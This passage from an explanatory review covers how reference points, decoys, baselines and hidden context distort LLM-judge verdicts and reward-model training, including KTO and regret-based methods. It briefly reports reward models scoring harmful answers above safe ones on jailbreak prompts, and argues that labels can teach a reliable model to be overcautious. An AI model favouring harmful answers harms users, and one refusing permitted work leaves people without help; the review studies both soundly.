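| Mistral 7B Instruct (after tuning) | 0.24 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4 | 0.38 | 0.05 |

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that tuning creates or amplifies human-like biases. The table supports this for decoys in only some cases. Flan-T5 chose the expensive product almost every time without a decoy, so its score could not rise. When the decoy cost even more, the model sometimes chose the decoy instead, which made its score negative.

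Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 act as recruiters for six jobs. In one example, a nurse with 3 years of clinical decision-making and 6 of patient care competes with a nurse who has 6 and 3. The decoy has 2 and 5, which is worse on both skills than the first nurse, the target. Valkanova and Yordanov averaged the results over all six orders of the candidates because both models had strong position biases. The decoy made GPT-3.5 more likely to choose the target for every job, and GPT-4 for every job except mechanical engineer. For that job, the effect appeared once the decoy had the same degree as the target. Warning the models about decoys did not remove the effect. GPT-4 also showed signs of a compromise effect, for instance when the third candidate had 1 year of one skill and 8 of the other.

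These models are now old. A more recent paper, *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026), tested a different kind of context by giving 12 models a choice between a standard and a premium version of each of 100 products. It started from a theory that shoppers first class a purchase as a treat or a practical matter, then attend more to quality if it is a treat and more to price if it is practical. The prompt suggested one class or the other by mentioning, for example, that the buyer was using a gift card or paying from a current account.

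Every model chose the premium version more often after a "treat" cue than after a "practical" one, on average more than twice as often. But the cues did not reliably change the models' attention in the way the theory predicts. Sun and colleagues estimated sensitivity to price and quality for ten of the models. A "treat" cue made the model both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality in only 26% of the combinations of model and cue, when 25% would be expected if the direction of each change were random.

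Neither larger model size nor step-by-step reasoning reliably reduced the effect of the cues. The two largest Qwen 3 models reacted less than the two smallest, but Gemma 3 27B reacted about three times as strongly as the 4B version. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash both reacted more than Qwen 3 32B. Reasoning did not reduce the effect in any of the four Qwen models and increased it in two.

Some of this sensitivity may be reasonable, since a buyer who mentions a treat probably wants better quality. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models may be inferring what the user prefers. The experiment didn't include a third option, so it can't show whether decoys still influence current models.

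### A third option in a list of labels

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested IIA directly in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, using words instead of numbers. They used Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. Most of the texts were customer requests, and the options were labels for what the customer wanted. For each text, they measured the odds of the correct label against the most plausible wrong one, then added a third label and measured the same odds again. The main results come from texts for which Jev gave both original labels a substantial probability.

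Every type of added label changed the odds by more than random variation could explain. An unrelated news topic that received at most 0.1% of the probability still typically changed them by a factor of about 1.2. A paraphrase of the wrong label changed them by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7:

| Average probability | Correct label | Wrong label | Paraphrase of the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 0.656 | 0.344 | |
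| Three options, if IIA holds | about 0.49 | about 0.25 | about 0.25 |
| Three options, measured | 0.640 | 0.236 | 0.124 |

Jev therefore treated the paraphrase much as people treat "feline". The correct label kept nearly all of its probability, and the two versions of the wrong label split the remaining probability unequally.

Adding a label that merely resembled the wrong one also lowered the wrong label's probability, and raised the odds of the correct label by about 10%. This is the opposite of the attraction effect, in which adding a similar option makes people more likely to choose the option it resembles. But the added label wasn't clearly inferior, as a decoy is, so the result does not rule out an attraction effect with a true decoy.

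The distortion grew with list length. With 255 options, the odds between the same two labels typically changed by a factor of 2.2 to 2.8. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option almost eliminated the dependence on the list, but picking the option with the highest probability of "yes" was right 8.7 percentage points less often.

### Verdicts that form a circle

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) can fail only when a third option is present, but comparisons of two answers at a time can also conflict with one another. A judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. These verdicts are intransitive, and no set of fixed scores can reproduce them.

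A circle can arise without any randomness. Suppose a judge ranks three answers on three criteria and prefers whichever of two answers wins on more of them:

| | Accuracy | Warmth | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| B | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| C | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

A judge that picks whichever option wins on more criteria can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This happens if A beats B on accuracy and warmth, B beats C on accuracy and brevity, and C beats A on warmth and brevity. A judge can also go in a circle by changing its criteria from pair to pair. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) finds that LLM judges do this, and that having the judge write one rubric per question and reuse it for every pair substantially reduces the problem.

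Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often a judge's preferences form a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A) on AlpacaEval, which compares every model with a version of GPT-4 Turbo. They took sets of three models and checked the judge's three verdicts on each instruction. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 4% to 8% of instructions produced circles, and the rate was highest when the three models were similar in quality. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23%, barely below the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each verdict, since two of the eight possible outcomes are circles.

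Position bias explains much of the intransitivity in language-model judges' verdicts. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, more than 96% of instructions included at least one verdict that depended on the order of the answers. Averaging GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts over both orders reduced intransitive verdicts by 17% to 44%, compared with choosing an order at random. Some intransitive verdicts remained even on instructions where order made no difference to any verdict. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but made intransitive verdicts more common, and allowing ties increased both position bias and intransitivity.

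After averaging over all the instructions, Xu and colleagues found no circular preferences among 20 models, but the ranking still depended on the baseline. When each model served as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout, and pairs of rankings agreed on 61% of positions on average.

They attribute this instability to intransitivity, but average win rates can depart from Bradley–Terry even when every verdict is consistent. Suppose that on half of the instructions A is better than B and B is better than C, while on the other half all three are equal. A then beats B 75% of the time, and B beats C 75% of the time. Bradley–Terry multiplies the odds, 3 × 3 = 9, and predicts that A beats C 90% of the time. A actually beats C 75% of the time, because the two are tied on the second half. Models with nearly equal win rates can also swap ranks by chance.

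Xu and colleagues propose a remedy that works whatever the cause. They compared every model with every other and fitted one set of Bradley–Terry scores to all the results. After a correction for length bias, this raised the rank correlation with Arena's human votes from 0.950 to 0.964. But a new model on a leaderboard of 20 then needs 19 sets of comparisons instead of one. Choosing opponents of similar strength as the results come in reduces this to five, with almost the same ranking.

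### Why a middling baseline ranks models best

Many leaderboards use a single baseline because it requires fewer comparisons. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured how much the choice of baseline (the "anchor" of the title) matters. Five open-weight judges each compared every pair of 22 models on all 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, a benchmark of difficult questions and creative writing tasks, for a total of 866,250 comparisons.

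These results gave each judge an all-pairs ranking. Don-Yehiya and colleagues then pretended that only the comparisons with one baseline were available, ranked the models from those, and repeated this for each of the 22 baselines. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 minus twice the share of pairs in the opposite order. These are some of the results with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge:

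| Baseline | τ with the all-pairs ranking | τ with Arena's human ranking | Informative comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 0.514 | 57.8% |
| o3 Mini | 0.948 | 0.486 | 61.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.913 | 0.457 | 59.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.844 | 0.571 | 57.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 0.448 | 50.9% |
| o3 | 0.818 | 0.324 | 45.5% |

Gemma is in the middle of the all-pairs ranking, o3 is at the top and Llama 4 Maverick is near the bottom. The 22 models form 231 pairs. The ranking based on Gemma reverses the all-pairs order for about 5 of them, and the one based on o3 reverses it for about 21. Baselines in the middle also gave the best agreement when other judges were used. A smaller test on AlpacaEval with 11 models showed the same pattern, with τ ranging from 0.964 for two middling baselines to 0.600 for the weak Falcon 40B.

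Agreement with the all-pairs ranking doesn't guarantee agreement with people. DeepSeek-V3's all-pairs ranking had a τ of only 0.495 with Arena's, and using Qwen3 235B as the baseline gave a higher τ despite its low score in the first column. Still, o3 was the worst baseline on both measures. Although developers usually take far more care over the judge than the baseline, changing the baseline altered agreement with the human ranking by roughly 0.2 to 0.3, depending on the judge, while the best and worst judges differed by 0.18.

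A baseline that nearly always wins is not useful for ranking the other models. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat all the other models. If two models both lose to o3 on a prompt, the result doesn't show which of them is better unless the judge records that one lost by more.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if they get different verdicts against the baseline. The informativeness of a baseline is the share of informative cases over all prompts and pairs:

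informativeness = (cases with different verdicts) / (prompts × pairs of models)

For example, if two of four models beat the baseline on a prompt and two lose, four of the six pairs have different verdicts, but none do if all four lose by the same margin. The judges used five verdicts, from a clear loss to a clear win. With DeepSeek-V3, informativeness ranged from 45% with o3 as the baseline to 61% with o3 Mini, so even the best baseline left 39% of cases without information. Informativeness accounted for about 59% of the variation in agreement with the all-pairs ranking, so other factors also matter.

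Uninformative prompts increase the number a benchmark needs. The next table shows how many prompts it takes to have an 80% chance of detecting that one model is better than another, using a one-sided test at the 5% level:

| Better model's share of informative prompts | Informative prompts needed | Total with the best baseline (61%) | Total with o3 (45%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
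| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |

Arena-Hard's 750 prompts are enough to detect a 60–40 difference with any of these baselines, but not a 55–45 difference. With a typical baseline, detecting the smaller difference takes 1,143 prompts, or 930 if the test also uses the size of each win, which is still more than Arena-Hard has.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend avoiding a common baseline where possible. Comparing three models directly takes three sets of comparisons, the same number as comparing each with an outside baseline. A researcher who has modified a training method can compare the new model with the old one. For a full leaderboard, they suggest choosing a mid-ranked model as the baseline and testing it on a few prompts first. With at least eight models, ten prompts were enough to estimate a baseline's informativeness well (a correlation above 0.91 with the full results).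 The choice also needs regular review, because a mid-ranked model becomes a weak one as newer models join the leaderboard.

### Lost information or a changed standard

A poorly chosen baseline can make a ranking unreliable even if the judge has no reference-point bias. Suppose A and B have fixed Bradley–Terry scores of 0 and 1. Against a baseline with a score of 0.5, A wins 38% of the time and B wins 62%, or about 283 and 467 wins on 750 prompts. Against a baseline with a score of 5, they win 0.7% and 1.8% of the time, or about 5 and 13 wins. The judge applies the same standard in both cases, but the gap between A and B against the stronger baseline could easily be due to chance.

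A reference-point effect would change the standard the judge applies. For example, a cold but accurate baseline might make warmth more noticeable, so that a judge gives it more weight and ranks B above A, while a warm baseline might have the opposite effect. Using more prompts would fix the loss of information, but the rankings from the two baselines would still conflict.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results fit the loss-of-information explanation well, since agreement was lowest with baselines at either end of the ranking and rose with the baseline's informativeness. But the results don't rule out that judges changed their standard. As the number of prompts grew to 750, the average single-baseline ranking came close to the all-pairs ranking in its agreement with people, but the ranking with o3 as the baseline stayed far behind. That could mean that o3 needs many more prompts, or that judges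 weigh qualities differently when one of the answers comes from o3. The circles that Xu and colleagues found on instructions without position bias are more direct evidence that a judge's criteria can change with the opponent, although random variation between near-equal answers may account for some of them.

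## What reward models and trained models learn from relative labels

Readers of a leaderboard can look up which baseline the models were compared with, but a reward model's scores include no record of the reference point. Turning comparisons into scores removes some effects of the reference point but leaves others, which then look like differences in quality.

### A free constant for every prompt

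Bradley–Terry predictions depend only on the gap between two scores, so adding any number c to every score for a prompt leaves them unchanged:

(s_A + c) − (s_B + c) = s_A − s_B

If a reward model scores answer A at 2 and answer B at 1, it predicts that A wins 73% of the time. Scores of 102 and 101, or −7 and −8, give the same prediction and the same training loss. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that comparisons determine the scores only up to an added constant. This constant can differ between prompts, because nobody compares an answer to one prompt with an answer to another. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that a reward model learns whether one answer should score above another, but gets no direct information about whether either is good.

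The constant is harmless if a developer only wants the best answer to each prompt. It matters when a developer compares scores across prompts, for example to keep the highest-scoring 30% of all answers as training data. Some methods also treat a prompt as difficult if its answers have a low average reward. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that this makes sense only if the rewards share fixed points across prompts. Otherwise, a low average may reflect only the choice of constant.

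In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) trained matched versions of two small reward models on human ratings from 0 to 4. One version learned both the differences between answers to a prompt and the prompt's average rating, while another learned only the differences. Each version then selected the top 30% of answers across 1,123 new prompts. With the larger model, the differences-only version was slightly better at ordering two answers to the same prompt (76.1% correct against 75.3%), but the answers it selected had an average human rating 0.12 points lower. In a second experiment, on preference pairs, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model selected answers rated 0.18 points lower than those selected by the version trained on averages.

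In practice, though, the level is not completely arbitrary. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also subtracted each prompt's average score, estimated from separate answers, from the scores of three existing reward models trained on comparisons. This made the selected answers worse by 0.15 to 0.33 points, so the original levels must have contained useful information. This is probably because a network applies what it learns to every prompt. If complete answers usually win, it may give high scores to all the answers to a prompt when all of them are complete. The training objective does not guarantee this, and a test that also uses comparisons would not show when it fails. Such a test may also overrate the model, since protocols can favour models trained on the kind of label they use.

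### Two bad answers and a refusal

Suppose a user asks for the dose of a medicine and both answers are wrong. The evaluator picks A, which is less dangerous. The label is correct, and Lambert notes that models can still learn from such pairs. But the label is identical to one for the better of two excellent answers.

The next step, training the language model, doesn't restore the missing level. The usual objective is the average reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for drifting away from the starting model. The best solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(score/β) and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. A constant added to every score multiplies all of them equally, so it drops out in the rescaling. With β = 1, the model's answers to the question about the dose might change like this:

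| Answer | Before training | After training, if the refusal scores 0 | After training, if the refusal scores 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose A (score 2) | 40% | 70% | 20% |
| Wrong dose B (score 1) | 40% | 26% | 7% |
| "I don't know, ask a pharmacist" | 20% | 5% | 73% |

The model has no threshold below which it declines to answer. It refuses more often only if the reward model scores a refusal higher than the wrong answers. If evaluators never compared a refusal with an answer that gave a wrong dose, the refusal's score depends on how the reward model generalises from other prompts.

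*From Approximation to Emergence* warns that if every losing answer is obviously bad, the data may teach crude habits of refusal or formatting but little about subtle errors. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), which concerns medical answers, points out that evaluators can prefer an answer because it is clear and confident, even when it is less accurate or less safe.

One remedy is to let evaluators reject every answer shown. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) treats rejection as an extra option with a score of 0, so an answer with a positive score is more likely to be acceptable than not. If the two wrong doses score −1 and −2, the evaluator rejects both with probability 1 / (1 + 0.37 + 0.14), or 67%. The method assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, which near-copies violate. A score of 0 also means "good enough for this prompt", which depends on the evaluator's own reference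 point.

### Which effects of the reference point survive

If a run of excellent answers makes an evaluator one point stricter about everything, both answers in a comparison lose a point, so the gap between them and the label stay the same. Comparisons remove this kind of effect, which is a good argument for using them.

An effect that changes the slope does not cancel. Take two answers with underlying qualities of 6 and 5, and an evaluator who weights losses 2.25 times as much as gains, as in the original estimate for prospect theory's value function, but without its curvature. Suppose the evaluator's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with these values as the scores:

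| Reference point | Value of the better answer | Value of the worse answer | Gap | Better answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 5.5 | 0.5 | −1.13 | 1.63 | 84% |
| 8 | −4.5 | −6.75 | 2.25 | 90% |

The answers are the same in every row. An evaluator who expects a 4 sees both answers as gains, while one who expects an 8 sees both as losses and feels the difference more strongly. A reward model trained on the second evaluator's labels will learn a gap more than twice as large as one trained on the first's. If each evaluator supplies half the labels, the better answer wins 82% of the time and the reward model learns a gap of 1.5, which matches neither evaluator.

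Asking evaluators how much better the winner is doesn't necessarily prevent this, because developers have often reduced their ratings to a win or loss before training, as Lambert notes.

The order of the two answers is still right, so picking the higher-scoring one works as well as before. But when the language model is trained, the gap between their scores determines how far the probabilities move. With β = 1, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the better answer by 2.7, and a gap of 2.25 multiplies them by 9.5. Training would therefore change the odds most on the prompts where evaluators happened to expect the most.

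The size of this effect depends on λ, and estimates of λ vary widely. With λ = 1.31, the value from a review of lotteries, the better answer wins 79% of the time when the reference point is 8. With λ = 1, it wins 73% of the time in every row. A higher win rate can also have causes other than loss aversion, such as evaluators making fewer careless mistakes, and the labels alone don't show which cause is responsible.

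An anchor can instead reduce the slope. If a number in view pulls each judgement 36% of the way towards itself, as the wheel of fortune did, the gap between the two answers shrinks from 1 to 0.64, and the better one wins only 65% of the time. The anchor's value doesn't affect the size of the new gap, because it shifts both judgements equally. This assumes the anchor changes the evaluator's opinion and not just their use of the scale.

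With a single quality, no reference point can reverse the label on average, because the better answer always has the higher value. With two qualities it can. Suppose answer A scores 9 for accuracy and 4 for warmth, and answer B scores 5 and 7, so that A is one point better in total:

| Expected accuracy and warmth | Value of A | Value of B | A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 7 | 6 | 73% |
| 10 and 10 | −15.75 | −18 | 90% |
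| 4 and 8 | −4 | −1.25 | 6% |

Evaluators who expect both high warmth and high accuracy exaggerate A's lead over B. Evaluators who are used to warm, inaccurate answers see A's coldness as a large loss and give less weight to its accuracy, which they see as a gain, so they nearly always pick B. More labels from these evaluators would only make the reward model more certain that B is better.

### The reference point as hidden context

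*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input. Its examples include who the evaluator is and which criterion they applied. An unrecorded reference point also fits the definition, because the input includes the prompt and the answers but not what else the evaluator read earlier.

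They proved that a reward model that pools such labels learns to rank answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory that here means an answer's average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn at random from a fixed set of answers, and a model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

Suppose 60% of evaluators have come to expect accuracy and rank three answers A, B, C, while the other 40% have come to expect warmth and rank them B, C, A:

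| | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

The reward model gives B the highest score, although 60% of evaluators prefer A to B. If the developer had collected only comparisons of A and B, A would have scored higher. Adding C reverses their order, even though C loses to B every time. So a third answer can change which of two answers scores higher, even if every evaluator sees only two answers at a time and is perfectly consistent. The scores also depend on which pairs the developer collects. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when no set of scores fits the data exactly, training finds the closest fit and gives more weight to pairs that appear more often.

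Pooling also discards the strength of preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-application chatbot that could mention Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 20 points to the 20% of students who need it and −1 point to the others, who find it annoying. Mentioning it is worth 3.2 points on average, but the response that does so loses 80% of comparisons. A model trained to predict ratings would learn the average value and mention the grants. This favours ratings if evaluators use the scale in the same way, but anchors and earlier items make that doubtful. Giving full weight to strong feelings can also be dangerous when a few evaluators have extreme ones.

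Hidden context does not always distort the ranking. If it adds the same kind of random variation to every answer independently, the learned order normally matches the order of average values. Passing moods may add variation of this kind, but a shared habit of expecting warm answers does not, because it always helps the same kind of answer.

Siththaranjan and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a dataset in which some evaluators had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on both halves combined, with no label showing which criterion each evaluator had used. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above a safe one in 52% of cases, the model trained on harmlessness did so in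 4%, and the combined model in 25%.

Their remedy was a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. A wide range may mean that evaluators judged the answer by different standards. When they scored answers by the bottom of the range, one version's rate of preferring harmful answers fell from 32% to 13%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. A second version's rate fell from 31% to 20%, and it lost 2 points of accuracy. Neither version could identify the cause of the disagreement. If a developer has recorded the context, giving it to the reward model as an input is more direct.

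### Expectations about the system being trained

Evaluators may also have expectations about the system that will learn from their labels. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested whether these expectations change preferences. Participants compared 15 pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car, each pairing a faster drive with a more cautious one. All the driving was legal. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video.

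People who had seen the crash chose the cautious drive more than those who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who had seen the crash was 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video.

The evidence is only suggestive. Dandekar and colleagues included just 138 of the 259 participants in the final analysis, 46 in each group, and counted only answers given with extreme confidence. The crash video could have affected who passed these filters. It might also have made people more cautious about driving in general. Participants' written comments on the car's skills were more negative after the crash, which fits the explanation based on beliefs but doesn't rule out general caution.

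An evaluator's beliefs about the agent's ability can make a label more useful. The paper's main example is a choice between a short road along a cliff and a long road away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but an evaluator who knows that the car drives clumsily should prefer the long one. In a simulation on a small grid with cliffs, labels usually worked best when the simulated evaluator correctly judged the agent's ability. When the agent made no random moves, training on labels from an evaluator who knew this gave an average score of 7.9, compared with 1.7 to 3.5 for evaluators who expected random moves. But when 10% of the agent's moves were random, labels from an evaluator who assumed a perfect agent gave a higher score than labels from one who knew the true rate (3.1 against 1.5).

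An evaluator of medical answers might similarly prefer an answer that says "see a doctor" to one that gives a specific dose, because they believe the model often gets doses wrong. The label then reflects both the quality of the answer and the evaluator's trust in the model. If the developer reuses the label to train a much more reliable model, that model may learn to be too cautious.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing evaluators what the current system can do before they start. To keep this from being manipulation, they say the developer should pick a representative sample of examples, including failures.

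### Changing the evaluator to fit the formula

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people judge in the way the training method assumes. Participants compared short routes in a delivery game where each move cost 1 point, a coin earned 1 and reaching the destination earned 50. People can judge a route by the points it has earned so far or by its regret, which is how far its decisions fall short of the best possible play. A detour to pick up a coin may earn more points than a direct route of the same length but have more regret, because it leaves the vehicle further from the destination.

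The researchers tried three ways of steering people towards one standard or the other:

- Displaying each route's points or regret next to it brought choices closer to the displayed standard, and reward models trained on these choices usually led to near-perfect play more often.
- Training people to calculate points or regret also changed their choices in the intended direction. When they moved on to a new game, people trained on points kept applying that standard, but people trained on regret did not, perhaps because the extra calculation had tired them.
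- Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect in some settings and for some standards.

One objection is that this changes the evaluator to suit the algorithm. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people express their preferences, not their underlying goals. This is plausible in the game, where the experimenters set the goals by assigning points. But there are no assigned points for judging an explanation of vaccines. If training makes evaluators of such texts more consistent with a formula, we can't tell whether they are expressing the same values more clearly or have adopted new ones.

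The experiment shows that making labels fit a reward model's assumptions more closely does not always improve what the model learns. People trained to judge by counting points followed that standard closely, but reward models based on the same standard learned comparatively poorly from their choices. Counting points ignored how close the vehicle was to its destination.

However, every interface influences evaluators, and if the developer doesn't choose the standard they judge by, the layout and the order of the items will determine it. Telling evaluators to judge accuracy before style also steers them, and few people would object to that. Steering is easier to justify when the developer can defend the standard on its own merits than when the standard's only advantage is that the algorithm assumes it.

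### KTO

Another approach is to build a reference point into the training method. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) did this with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, named after the psychologists who developed prospect theory. It was an alternative to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a 2023 method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. KTO needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for a single answer, such as a user's thumbs up or down.

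KTO first calculates an implied reward, r. This is the logarithm of how much more likely the model has become to give the answer than it was before this training. The reference point z is the average of r over the answers the model now tends to give. The value of an answer is:

λ_D · σ(β(r − z)) if the answer is desirable

λ_U · σ(β(z − r)) if the answer is undesirable

Here σ is the S-shaped curve from the Bradley–Terry formula, and β (usually 0.1) controls how quickly it flattens. A desirable answer has a value of 0.5 when r equals z, 0.73 when r is 10 points above z, and 0.95 when r is 30 points above z, so raising r further adds little. Ethayarajh and colleagues chose this curve because the original value function caused numerical problems.

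Calculating z exactly would be slow, so KTO estimates it by matching each prompt in a small batch with an answer to a different prompt and averaging the resulting values of r. If the average is negative, KTO uses 0. Ethayarajh and colleagues defend this shortcut partly by arguing that people's reference points are biased too, towards outputs they have recently judged. But z describes the model in training, and the user who clicked thumbs down had a different reference point, which the data don't record.

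By default, λ_D and λ_U are both 1, so there is no loss aversion. The recommended settings give desirable examples as a group 1 to 1.5 times the weight of undesirable ones, which is the reverse of loss aversion. The paper suggests the opposite weighting for tasks such as preventing toxic answers. The weights depend on an answer's label, not on whether it is above or below the reference point, so they match λ in prospect theory only once training has put all desirable answers above that point and all undesirable ones below it.

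The researchers varied these settings in a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on school mathematics (GSM8K) and a collection of difficult reasoning tasks (BBH). The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Training method | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO, default | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO without a reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with a straight line instead of a curve | 42.0 | 6.1 |
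| KTO, undesirable answers count double | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| KTO, desirable answers count double | 43.0 | 45.3 |

The reference point improves KTO's results slightly, and the curve improves them much more. Weighting bad answers twice as heavily as good ones, which is close to the classic estimate of loss aversion in people, makes the results much worse on these tests but little different on two others. KTO's success is therefore not evidence that evaluators are loss averse. The curve may help simply because it makes KTO largely ignore examples whose implied reward is extremely high or low, some of which have the wrong label.

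KTO can use information that comparisons leave out. If users mark both wrong doses as undesirable, training lowers the probability of both, which leaves more probability for other answers, including a refusal. This advantage disappears if the developer makes the labels by splitting up comparisons, as Ethayarajh and colleagues did in most of their experiments. For simplicity, they treated the preferred answer in each pair as desirable and the other as undesirable, an assumption they call naive. Under this assumption, the less dangerous of two wrong doses is labelled desirable, and the weaker of two excellent answers is labelled undesirable.

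Other researchers have since applied KTO to image generators (*Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, 2024) and to the factual accuracy of reasoning models (*MR-Align*, 2025). In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) train simulated robots with two kinds of label. Comparisons teach the robot which of two movements is better, while labels of "safe" or "unsafe" go into a loss modelled on KTO's. The safety labels are useful because the safer of two movements may still be unsafe.

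### Judging by regret

Gong and colleagues model the comparisons in terms of regret, so the reference point is the best the robot could have done. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to language models in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*. They argue that people judge a half-finished solution by where it seems to be heading and by what the writer could have done instead. Their method, RePO, adds a term to DPO's score for how far the rest of the answer departs from what the best model would write.

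Regret doesn't depend on the free constant, because adding a number to every reward raises the best possible result and the actual result equally. Kim and colleagues count this as an advantage over methods that fix the level by convention, for instance by giving "I don't know" a reward of zero. But it also means regret can't show whether an answer is good enough, because a poor answer has little regret if nothing much better was available.

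In their experiments, RePO clearly beat DPO but not KTO. These are results for a model with 4 billion parameters:

| Method | AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard win rate | MATH, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 32.9% | 44.5% | 56.7% |
| KTO | 52.3% | 63.9% | 67.4% |
| RePO | 55.1% | 60.1% | 65.5% |

Two methods based on different theories of the evaluator did about equally well, so the results don't show which theory is right. The labels for the mathematics tests couldn't have shown this either, because Kim and colleagues labelled correct solutions as preferred and incorrect ones as rejected, which involved no human regret. They also describe KTO as incorporating loss aversion, but its default settings don't include it.

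The priming study is a better test of regret as a theory of human judgement. The best possible drive from a given position is the same whichever video a person watched beforehand, so a pure regret model predicts that the crash video would make no difference. Dandekar and colleagues' model replaces the best possible driver with the driver the evaluator believes the car to be, and so predicts the shift towards caution that they found.

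## How to measure reference-point dependence

Before training on a set of labels, a developer can test whether the labels depend on the reference point by changing only the context of an answer.

### The basic design

Suppose the question is whether the answers an evaluator has just read affect the rating of the next one. The procedure is:

1. Choose about 200 answers of varied quality, and establish the quality of each by a separate method.
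2. Prepare two contexts for each answer that differ only in the reference point. For example, four poor answers to other questions come first in one context and four excellent ones in the other. If the earlier answers carry scores, vary the scores separately from the texts.
3. Have the evaluator judge every answer twice in each context, in random order. An LLM judge needs a fresh conversation and a newly generated response each time. People remember, so give the two contexts to different people or leave time between them.
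4. For each answer, subtract the average rating in one context from the average in the other.
5. Average these shifts over the answers, and calculate the margin of error from how much the shift varies between answers.

The text of the answer has to stay identical across contexts, which is easy to overlook when a context can influence the writer as well as the judge. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had a language model answer a question, read the views of six invented people and answer again. A lower rating for the second answer could mean that the answer got worse or that the judge reacted to the views. To separate these effects, they had judges rate the same second answer with and without the views in the prompt. Seeing the views made the invented people's influence on the answer look larger to some of the six judges and smaller to others. Averaging over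 judges would hide these opposite shifts, so studies need to report results for each judge.

The second judgement in each context measures the noise floor, which is how often verdicts change when nothing else does. As Anand points out, a design with a single run can't estimate this. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't guarantee a noise floor of zero. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 50 pairs of answers ten times at temperature 0, and two runs on the same pair disagreed 6.4% of the time on average. All the disagreement came from ten of the pairs. The four small judges in *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) changed none of 100 verdicts when they were given the same pairs again in the same order, but changed 19 to 47 of them when the order of the answers was swapped. For those judges, practically every flip was due to order.

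### Excess flips

For verdicts such as yes or no, the simplest measure is:

excess flip rate = flips across contexts − flips within one context

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, used this measure to compare LLM judges with decision models that return probabilities, such as Jev. The typical decision model looked more robust than the typical LLM judge of 2026 in eight of eleven tests when they counted all flips, but in three when they counted only excess flips. Most of the decision models hardly ever change a verdict by chance, so subtracting chance flips barely lowers their count.

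A judge might accept an answer 90% of the time after poor answers and 60% of the time after excellent ones. Two verdicts then differ 18% of the time in the first context (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) and 48% of the time in the second (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). One verdict from each context will differ 42% of the time, which is 9 points more than the average within-context rate of 33%.

Both contexts need repeating. In the example, a developer who had repeated only the second would calculate 42 − 48 = −6 points and conclude that the context had no effect. Lukassen and colleagues repeated only the original prompt, but this matters little because most of their judges were so consistent.

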